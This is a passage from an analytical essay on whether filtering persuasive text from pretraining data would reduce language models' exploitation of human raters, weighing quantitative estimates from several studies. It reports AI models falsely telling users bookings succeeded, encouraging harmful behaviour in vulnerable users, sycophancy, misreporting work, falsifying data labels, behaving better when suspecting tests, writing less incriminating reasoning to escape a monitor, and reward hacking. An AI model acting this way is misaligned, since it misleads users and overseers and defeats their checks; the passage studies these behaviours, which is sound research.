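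This estimate of *p* could also be too high. If raters accepted an extra 24.1% of the wrong answers, which made up half the total, overall approval should have risen by 12 points, but it rose by only 6.0. Raters may also have rejected more right answers. The samples differed too, because Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on the roughly 100 questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Assuming one rating for each answer, a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise in that rate is 11 to 38 points, which puts *p* between 5% and 19%.

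A larger uncertainty is how far this applies to a current model on ordinary tasks. The researchers chose hard questions, and a commercial model doesn't get half its answers wrong. The table below shows how the break-even reduction *r\** changes under different assumptions, with the loss of usefulness held at 0.002, as in the earlier medical adviser example.

| Assumption | *p* | *r\** if *h* = 1 | *r\** if *h* = 5 |
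|---|---|---|---|
| Half of answers wrong, 24.1-point rise (original experiment) | 12% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 28% wrong, same rise (repaired model) | 6.7% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 5% wrong, same rise | 1.2% | 17% | 3.3% |
| 5% wrong, 2-point rise | 0.1% | 200% | 40% |
| No rise | 0 | Never pays | Never pays |

If *p* is high, the dispute over the original experiment matters less, because a filter that removed 3% of exploitation would be justified whether *p* is 12% or 6.7%. For a model whose exploited answers do little harm, however, filtering could plausibly be justified if *p* is 1.2% but not if it is 0.1%. A developer should therefore focus on finding out whether *p* is above or below about 1%.

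Giving raters three minutes to judge an answer to someone else's question also doesn't represent real use well. In practice, people may spend an hour checking an answer before they rely on it, or not check it at all. A developer could repeat the experiment with its own model and its users' questions, but the expensive part would be having experts establish which answers were wrong.

### Users who click approval

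Besides paying raters, developers collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks cost nothing and reflect what customers like, but they are probably easier to exploit than paid raters' judgments.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so feedback training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so training on their feedback can reinforce different behaviour for different people.

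Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to disapprove when the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers designed only 2% of these users to approve when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage it in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions of the vulnerable users did not call them gullible.

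In this example *p* could be no higher than 2%, even if the model exploited every vulnerable user every time. A test on 50 ordinary users would include, on average, one vulnerable user. Standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original. A model can therefore have a low average rate and still consistently harm a small group, and the harm per answer may be very large for that group.

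Another language model simulated the users and their approval, so these results show what training can do when feedback is bad in a particular way, but not how often real feedback is bad. Williams and colleagues cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but that support is now weaker. Micah Carroll, who co-led the work on user feedback, later took part in the re-examination.

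There is one well-documented case from a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

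OpenAI also relied too heavily on approval when it decided to release the update. Its standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

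The episode supports the claim that rewarding user approval can make a deployed model worse, but it doesn't give a value for *p* because OpenAI didn't publish how often the model's answers were sycophantic. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Flattery isn't always rater exploitation, either. Saying "Great question" hardly misleads anyone, but praising a plan to stop taking medication could mislead someone badly.

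A study by Stanford researchers, published in *Science* in March 2026, comes closer to a rate. They collected about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, keeping only those where most commenters thought the poster was in the wrong. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article about the study, reports that 11 AI models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. One poster had tied a bag of rubbish to a tree branch in a park after finding no bin. 24 Chasa's *Проучване* reports that GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

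The researchers then gave 2,405 people a conversation with an AI model about a conflict. People who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. User feedback would reinforce this pattern. But the 51% applies only to posts chosen because the author was at fault, and Reddit commenters are not always right. If 2% of a chatbot's conversations were like this and users always accepted the flattering answer, *p* from this source would be about 1%.

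### Current models

The models in these experiments are old. The latest published figures come mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety testing, and few measure anything like *p*.

The most useful figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to its coding agent and had two models redo the last step of each. An automated monitor looked for misaligned behaviour and graded it from 0 to 4. Low grades cover behaviour such as overstating confidence or claiming more success than the model achieved. Grade 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission.

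| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a flag at grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks with a flag at grade 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |

If the monitor missed nothing, *p* for Astra on these tasks would be at most about 14%. It is probably much lower, because many flags don't involve misleading anyone, and the employee may notice a false claim. If a quarter of the low-grade flags were for false or overstated reports, and employees believed a third of those, *p* would be about 1.1%. Both fractions are guesses, since OpenAI does not publish either.

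Comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra suggest that misleading reports are becoming rarer. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra in coding tasks designed to tempt models into doing so. When a task needed web search and the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't measure how common such failures are in normal use.

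Some of the improvement may not be real. The monitor judged behaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned that possibility in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model did this, the fall in serious flags remained about as large. That partly addresses the concern about suspected tests, but not the concern about missing information in the reasoning.

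Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo cautions that Astra's low rates are not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment, because the tests lasted only three days and Astra's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

Anthropic's figures are harder to convert into a rate. Its automated audit scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, combining how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is (*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026). A score of 2 could mean frequent mild flattery or rare dangerous flattery. Anthropic's testers also found that Opus 4.7 tended to give in when users pushed back.

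Later models have mostly improved. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8 as much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 was also slightly more likely to be too discouraging. A developer that trained only against flattery could replace flattering answers with overly discouraging ones.

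None of these tests measures how often people accept a current model's wrong answers. Until one does, I judge a reasonable working range for *p* to be 0.1% to a few per cent, with 1% as a middle guess. The upper end is for hard tasks that people can't easily check, and for products trained heavily on user approval.

### How much harm does an exploited answer do?

A developer can estimate *h* from how often people act on a bad answer and how much that harms them. The following numbers are invented and based on the assumption that a good answer saves someone 15 minutes.

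In casual chat, *h* is usually close to zero. For example, someone who believes the wrong release date for a film loses almost nothing. It can be higher for personal advice. Lee reports that in the *Science* experiment, the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% on one exploratory measure after a conversation with a sycophantic model. The harm from an unsent apology may range from nothing to the end of a friendship.

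The harm is larger still for people who are unwell. Clubic's *IA* describes Psychosis-Bench, a test in which researchers led by the neurologist Joshua Au Yeung simulated users with delusions. Each of its 16 scenarios has 12 exchanges, in which the false beliefs become more extreme. A model that agrees each time may please the user while the illness gets worse. Such conversations would be a very small share of the total, but the harm from one could outweigh the benefit of thousands of good answers.

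In coding, *h* depends on how the work is checked. If an automatic test finds an error and fixing it takes five minutes, *h* is a third. If a programmer spends two hours finding it the next day, *h* is 8. Suppose one such error in 100 reaches customers and takes 500 hours to fix. That adds an average of 5 hours per error, or another 20 good answers. *h* then rises to about 28, and most of the harm comes from the rare errors that reach customers.

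The same reasoning applies to medical advice. Suppose one in 1,000 accepted wrong answers delays treatment, and the user loses a month of healthy life as a result. A month contains about 2,900 quarter-hours, so *h* is about 3. If one in 100 has this effect, *h* is about 29. The value of 5 in the earlier example is therefore plausible, but so is a value several times higher or lower.

People are likely to miss errors most often in subjects they don't understand, such as medicine, law and finance, where errors also do more harm. *p* and *h* therefore tend to be high together, and a developer who averages them separately can underestimate the harm. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are casual conversation (*p* = 0.1%, *h* = 0.1) and 10% are answers to medical questions (*p* = 2%, *h* = 5). Adding up the harm by task gives about 0.010 per answer, while multiplying the average *p* by the average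 *h* gives only 0.0017. If filtering reduces usefulness by 0.002, the correct figure gives an *r\** of 20%, and the mistaken one gives 117%, which would rule out filtering altogether.

In safety evaluation, an average per answer is hardly meaningful. A model may give a few thousand answers to its testers and billions to its users, so even a high rate of exploitation among testers adds almost nothing to *p*, although testers use those answers to decide what reaches everyone else. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's research task, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human who asked about them, or withheld a correction. If the task had been a real safety study, someone might have relied on the false labels to approve a model. That harm belongs in the separate term for rare disasters, not in *h*.

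## How much rater exploitation could filtering remove?

The relative reduction *r* has the least evidence of the four quantities in the break-even condition. No one appears to have tested persuasion filtering directly as of October 2026, so an estimate has to combine how filtering has affected other abilities with what researchers know about where a model's persuasiveness comes from.

The initial reduction is the fall in exploitation a developer would see if feedback training restored none of what the filter removed. The reduction in the deployed model is probably smaller.

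### What filtering did to weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues tested filtering on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a subject well suited to filtering. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise the filtered model might have scored lower because it had less training data.

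The team tried six classifiers, ranging from matching a list of weapons-related names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content. They had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had language models write some. Answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless examples, and answers to weapons questions as harmful ones. Claude with the written definition did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier catches more harmful documents and flags fewer harmless ones.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

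Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole dataset would have cost too much, so the team scanned the data with the small model and, in one version, added Claude as a second step. That version failed: the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a written definition misses distinctions a classifier can learn from examples. Both problems would probably be worse for persuasion, which is harder to define.

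The small classifier worked better alone. At the team's chosen threshold, accuracy on multiple-choice weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction, which is correct but easy to misread because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

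### Relative to what?

Random guessing would get 25% of these weapons questions right. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that and the filtered model 5.8, so filtering removed a third of the margin over guessing. The relative reduction is much smaller when measured against other baselines.

| Way of stating the fall | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 33.7 − 30.8 | 2.9 points |
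| Share of all correct answers | 2.9 / 33.7 | 9% |
| Share of correct answers above chance | 2.9 / 8.7 | 33% |

Of the three figures, 33% is the fairest measure of how much knowledge filtering removed, since no filter can stop a model from guessing. But if the model guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, it knew only about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% afterwards.

A small margin over chance also makes the percentage imprecise. Chen and colleagues report each score with an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, a rough 95% interval for the relative reduction is 22% to 44%. They also compared several thresholds before selecting one, which may make the reduction look slightly larger than it is.

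The same ambiguity would arise in a test of persuasion filtering. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, feedback training raised the rater false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1%. Suppose a persuasion filter had held the final rate to 57.1%. That 8-point reduction is 12% of the unfiltered final rate and 33% of the 24.1-point rise. The value of *r* is 33%, because the earlier estimate of *p* counted only the rise. A developer whose break-even reduction was 20% would wrongly reject this filter if they used the 12% figure.

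A developer could also make the opposite mistake of reading "a third less exploitation" as a large change in the product. If *p* is 1%, a filter with *r* = 33% prevents 33 exploited answers in 10,000, and whether that is a lot depends on *h*.

It would be convenient to borrow 33% as an estimate for persuasion. There are good reasons to expect less.

### Why a skill may be harder to remove than a fact

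A filter that catches 90% of its target documents may remove much of an ability if those documents are rare, but not if they are common. If 200 documents in a pretraining dataset explain one step in making a weapon, the filter leaves 20, which may be too few for the model to learn the step reliably. If 50 million documents support a conclusion with a confident-sounding statistic, it leaves 5 million, which is plenty to learn from.

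These numbers are invented, but some results from later stages of training fit the pattern. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted unwanted behaviours in the post-training data of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tried four ways of stopping the model from learning them. It reports that filtering out individual tokens did well when the behaviour was confined to short stretches of text, but did worse than the other methods when the behaviour was broad and diffuse. The second result is the relevant one for persuasion data, because building a one-sided case is an extremely diffuse behaviour.

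A tendency can also survive when a filter removes every visible example of it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on synthetic records of an AI agent at work could pick up the disposition of the model that generated the records, even after the harmful actions were deleted. Fine-tuning on another model's output differs from pretraining on the web, so this is only suggestive. It would matter more to a developer whose pretraining data includes a lot of text from existing chatbots, which have already learned what people approve of.

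The closest pretraining evidence on filtering to change a disposition is also discouraging. *Alignment Pretraining* found that removing text about AI added only marginal benefits to its main method, and that these benefits shrank after post-training. Filtering seems to have more lasting effects on knowledge. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, cites evidence that the effects of filtering biothreat data can withstand extensive adversarial fine-tuning and that token-level filtering becomes more effective with scale.

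A persuasion filter would reduce rater exploitation more if models relied on specific knowledge of psychology than if they relied on a general ability to argue. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much they rely on each.

### What makes a model persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

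They then varied what might make a model more persuasive. The last column below divides each gain by the persuasive effect without it.

| Change | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | 1.59 | 15% |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.63 | 6% |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) | 4% |
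| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 27% |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 5% |

The reward model is the closest thing here to feedback training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. This made Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

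This procedure didn't change Llama, which could already write the more persuasive replies. The reward model only selected them. This supports one part of the case for filtering, because selection would increase persuasiveness less if a filter made such replies rarer among the 12 candidates. But the selected replies also contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and a persuasion filter isn't designed to remove facts.

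Each conversation used one of eight prompts, including a basic one whose only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares six of the other prompts with the basic one. It also shows how many checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment, where they made 4.3 with the basic prompt.

| Strategy in the prompt | Persuasion compared with basic prompt | Checkable claims |
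|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 points | 21.8 |
| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences) | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The two strategies that rely most on psychological technique did worse than no strategy. Across all the prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Claims aren't the whole explanation, though, because in the third experiment the prompt about social norms produced almost three times as many claims as the basic one and was no more persuasive. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

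Filtering out research on influence and cognitive bias would be less effective if models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant-looking facts, because they learn to do that from encyclopaedias, news reports and scientific papers. A model that had never read about loss aversion could still produce 20 claims in support of a wrong answer.

A supporter of filtering could fairly reply that every model in the study had read persuasive text in pretraining. The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points, and some of that effect may have come from techniques the models used without instructions. A model asked to use deep canvassing might also do it clumsily. The experiment shows that requesting a psychological technique adds little, but it didn't test models that had never encountered one. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to these strategies as current AI carries them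 out.

As a rough comparison, a tenfold cut in pretraining computation would lower a leading model's persuasive effect from about 10.6 points to 9.0, or by 15%, based on the trend across models. Such a cut would weaken the model at nearly everything. Removing a few academic subjects would probably not reduce persuasion by more than that, although it could, because a filter targets persuasion specifically.

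### How far does political persuasion resemble rater exploitation?

Exploitation requires a rater to accept a bad answer, but opinions about taxes or immigration have no correct answer. In these experiments, 81% of the models' claims were also rated as accurate, and a filter might reduce accurate and misleading persuasion by different amounts.

Raters also have a different job from the participants in the political experiments, because they look for mistakes and usually judge a finished answer instead of holding a conversation. In those experiments, GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further by talking to people than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. Skills such as adapting to objections may therefore matter less with raters, and filtering persuasion data would then remove even less exploitation.

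However, the finding about facts seems to transfer well to raters. A rater with three minutes cannot check 20 claims. In the political experiments, prompting the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Wen and colleagues' model also gave its raters invented statistics.

Filtering would reduce that kind of invention only partly, if at all. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, so falsehood seems to be more a by-product of producing many claims than the reason they work. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) adds that models trained to persuade sometimes fail to recognise their own fabrications as false, and that they get worse at this as training continues. Such models could invent statistics without having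 seen texts about deception in pretraining.

Developers should also measure how often the model misleads raters, rather than how often it uses manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that how often a model used such tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. If a filtered model used half as many emotional appeals but misled raters just as often, counting the appeals would give *r* = 50% when the true value was zero.

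### Does training on persuasive text help?

If persuasive text in pretraining data makes a model more persuasive, filtering it out should make the model less persuasive. The two studies on this question have conflicting results.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere and colleagues assigned 835 people in the US to read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Each text was either a neutral statement or written by GPT-4 or one of three successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first version had trained on conspiracy websites. The second trained further on claims paired with persuasive arguments. The third then went through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, in this case the argument that had changed more minds.

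Their results are almost the reverse of those from the UK. (*d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.)

| Training | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive text | +0.26 points, not significant | *d* = 0.30, significant |
| Selecting or training for what persuades | +2.32 points on open models | *d* = 0.03, not significant |

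Random error is unlikely to explain the difference in the first row. The 0.26-point result implies a 95% interval of roughly −2% to +9% of the baseline effect, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues report a 73% increase in attitude change. They say their finding agrees with the larger study, which they describe as favouring fine-tuning, but fine-tuning was the method that failed in that study.

Differences in the starting models may explain part of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models already trained for ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues used a Llama model that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests, and they trained it on conspiracy text because it still refused to write persuasively. They prompted it for its honest opinion in that stage and for a more persuasive version of the user's text in the next. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning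 to follow the new instruction rather than from new persuasive skill.

The second row is easier to reconcile because the methods have little in common. The UK researchers used tens of thousands of new conversations to train a judge, which then chose among replies. Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from the same arguments they had used for fine-tuning, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Their result is also imprecise. With about 175 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.24, so the gain could be almost as large as the one from fine-tuning.

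The smaller study has a more basic problem, which is that GPT-4, prompted to persuade and given details about each reader, changed opinions no more than the neutral text, a single sentence asserting the claim. In the UK experiments, a written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. Either GPT-4's texts were unusually weak or the smaller study was poor at detecting persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis, which they attribute to an oversight.

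Taken at face value, though, their result gives filtering its most favourable case. The average change in attitude was 0.056 with the neutral text, 0.103 after conspiracy training and 0.178 after training on persuasive arguments. After subtracting the neutral text, undoing the persuasive training would remove 62% of the effect. (Without that subtraction it would be 42%, so the choice of baseline matters here too.)

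A persuasion filter probably couldn't match that. The model had already read a great deal of persuasive writing in pretraining, and fine-tuning then trained it on a concentrated set of examples ten times over. A filter would remove text scattered through a vast dataset, which isn't the reverse of that procedure. The UK result is more reliable because it comes from a far larger, preregistered study. It suggests that a model that can already hold a conversation gains little from more examples of persuasion, so it may also lose little if some are removed.

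### A range for each scope

The initial reduction depends on how much exploitation works through argument, and on how much less successful those arguments would be after filtering:

initial reduction = (share of exploitation that depends on argument) × (fall in the success of misleading arguments)

Persuasion filtering would hardly affect exploitation that doesn't depend on argument, such as programs that pass a rater's simple tests or false reports that a booking succeeded. For a general assistant, 60% is a plausible estimate of the share that does depend on argument. All the numbers in the table are judgements, not measurements, and each range is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true value.

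| Filter scope | Fall in success of misleading arguments | Initial reduction | Middle guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals of manipulation | 0–5% | 0–3% | 1% |
| Research on influence and cognitive bias | 0–15% | 0–9% | 3% |
| All persuasive writing | 5–50% | 3–30% | 12% |

The figures for manuals are low because scam scripts are a tiny part of a model's training data, and a model doesn't need them to give a wrong answer about a long passage. For research on influence, the upper limit of 15% comes from the comparison with a tenfold smaller training run. The middle guess is much lower because the psychological prompts did not help.

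The range for filtering all persuasive writing is wide because nobody has tried anything like it. Its upper limit lies between the 33% that Chen and colleagues achieved on an easier subject and the 62% from the most favourable reading of Dalmiere and colleagues. The lower limit reflects how much argument would remain in textbooks, news reports and ordinary conversation, however strict the filter. The two narrower filters could also increase exploitation slightly, as the failed classifier in the weapons experiment showed.

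These guesses are far below the 20%, 25% and 40% in the invented comparison of options for the medical adviser. They should be lower still for a coding assistant. If only 20% of its rater exploitation depends on argument, every initial reduction in the table shrinks by two-thirds, and the middle guess for the widest filter falls to 4%.

For a product with *p* = 1% and *h* = 5, the middle guesses imply that a developer should give up no more than 5 good answers in 10,000 for the manuals filter, 15 for the research filter and 60 for the widest one. If an exploited answer does only as much harm as a good answer does good (*h* = 1), those limits fall to 1, 3 and 12 in 10,000.

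## Would feedback training restore the removed skill, and what is a delay worth?

If misleading arguments still earn approval during feedback training, the model may learn to make them by trial and error, even if filtering removed the examples from pretraining. The initial reductions estimated above (about 1%, 3% and 12% for the three scopes) would then shrink, possibly to nothing.

A learner doesn't need to read about deception to fool a rater. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips came closer to the goal. The people saw the scene from only one angle. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and did not learn to hold anything.

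A claw moving at random will sometimes block the camera. A language model's early attempts depend much more on its pretraining, so filtering the pretraining data could make some tricks rarer. That might stop feedback training from finding them, or it might only slow it down.

### How long did filtering last for biology?

The best evidence that the effects of filtering can last comes from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens of text each. One model trained on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The strictest filter dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, without passing them to a classifier. The filtered models repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same total.

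The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, going through the set twice. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which contained little relevant biology, restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

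The filtered models could still use the missing facts if someone supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. A persuasion filter would have the same gap, because a user who pastes in a sales manual, or a search tool that returns an article on negotiating tactics, would supply the removed material.

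There is reason to doubt that this durability would carry over to persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, which fits the O'Brien team's suspicion about propensities.

The other reason is that recovery was much faster in *DETER*, which removed the fifth of its pretraining text with the most medical content. A filtered model with about a billion parameters then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text.

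The two results are compatible because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it can't answer a hard question about a virus without knowing the relevant fact. Persuasive writing is more like style than factual knowledge, so the faster recovery is probably the better guide to how quickly persuasive skill would return.

### Learning from text and learning from reward

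Neither experiment used feedback training. Fine-tuning on a virology paper gives the model the missing facts directly, while feedback training only scores answers the model has written. A model would be very unlikely to recover the name of a particular mutation this way, because it would have to guess the name and a hurried rater couldn't tell whether the guess was right.

Persuasive tactics are easier to find by trial and error, because a rater can reward a tactic without recognising it and many tactics are short. For example, a model can add a precise-looking statistic in a few words.

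Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented statistic that wins approval, and each step of feedback training makes such answers 10% more common. Because this growth compounds, a filter that cuts the starting rate to one in 10,000 delays the tactic by only about 24 steps. Each further tenfold cut adds about 24 more, so a starting rate of one in 100,000 gives a delay of about 48 steps.

The exception is a tactic so rare that the model never tries it. If training covers 200 steps with 1,000 answers each, a tactic with a starting rate of one in 100,000 would turn up about twice. At one in 10 million, it would have only a 2% chance of turning up at all.

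*SimHack* (2026) studies when reward hacking takes over, defined as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers exploit the reward. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point earlier, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training settings. A developer therefore can't work out how long filtering would delay rater exploitation from how rarely the filtered model misleads people before feedback training.

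### Does reinforcement learning create skills or strengthen them?

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do, a thorough filter might have a lasting effect. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

Several results suggest that feedback training mainly strengthens existing skills. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer at least once in 256 attempts. It concludes that the base models already contained all the trained models' lines of reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. In *OMEGA* (2025), training improved the skills that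 models practised, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

Other experiments found that reinforcement learning did extend what models could do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that it helped models solve longer problems than those covered in pretraining. The gain was largest, at more than 22 points, when pretraining had included a limited number of fairly hard problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The models learned to combine familiar steps into solutions with structures they had not seen before.

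*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on what the model can do at the start, which would explain both sets of results. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, but gave them no examples that combined the two. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that required both. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third solved 48% on average. Before reinforcement learning, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems when given 64 attempts at each.

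Qu's other results show that reinforcement learning can build on a very low initial success rate. Models trained on only one operation alone, and then on 300 combined examples, succeeded in 0.1–0.5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%. A persuasion filter that made misleading arguments rare, without eliminating them, could similarly leave a model with a weak skill that feedback training could strengthen.

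A filtered model would probably still have some of the removed skill when feedback training begins. Ordinary text contains factual statements, confident language and replies to anticipated objections, and a model that can produce each of these will sometimes combine them to defend a wrong answer. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning brings rapid gains when it only has to select among ways of reasoning the model has already learned.

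The result most favourable to filtering comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which compared two models of similar size on the game Countdown. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

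The researchers then further pretrained two copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, one on text rich in these habits and the other on text containing very few. After reinforcement learning, the first copy matched Qwen, while the second improved only a little and still showed few of the habits. So a general habit, not just a fact, can stay missing through 250 steps of training that would have rewarded it.

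This is encouraging for filtering, but Llama lacked the habits to begin with, so the experiment did not test removing them from a model that would otherwise have had them. The habits are also uncommon even in mathematical text, while persuasion is common in all kinds of text. A less encouraging result from the same work is that a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits let Llama catch up, even when every example reached a wrong answer. If a developer's example answers early in post-training are fluently argued, they could likewise restore the skill before any rater has judged an answer.

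The closest evidence on persuasion itself supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 100 steps of training for persuasion raised fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six, and the benefit of starting with clean demonstrations faded as training continued.

### How a delay becomes a reduction

If feedback training restores the skill, but later than it would have appeared in an unfiltered model, the value of the delay depends on when training stops.

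In this invented example, exploitation starts at step 50 in an unfiltered model, climbs evenly for 100 steps and stays at its ceiling from step 150. Training stops at step 200. Filtering delays the whole climb without changing its shape.

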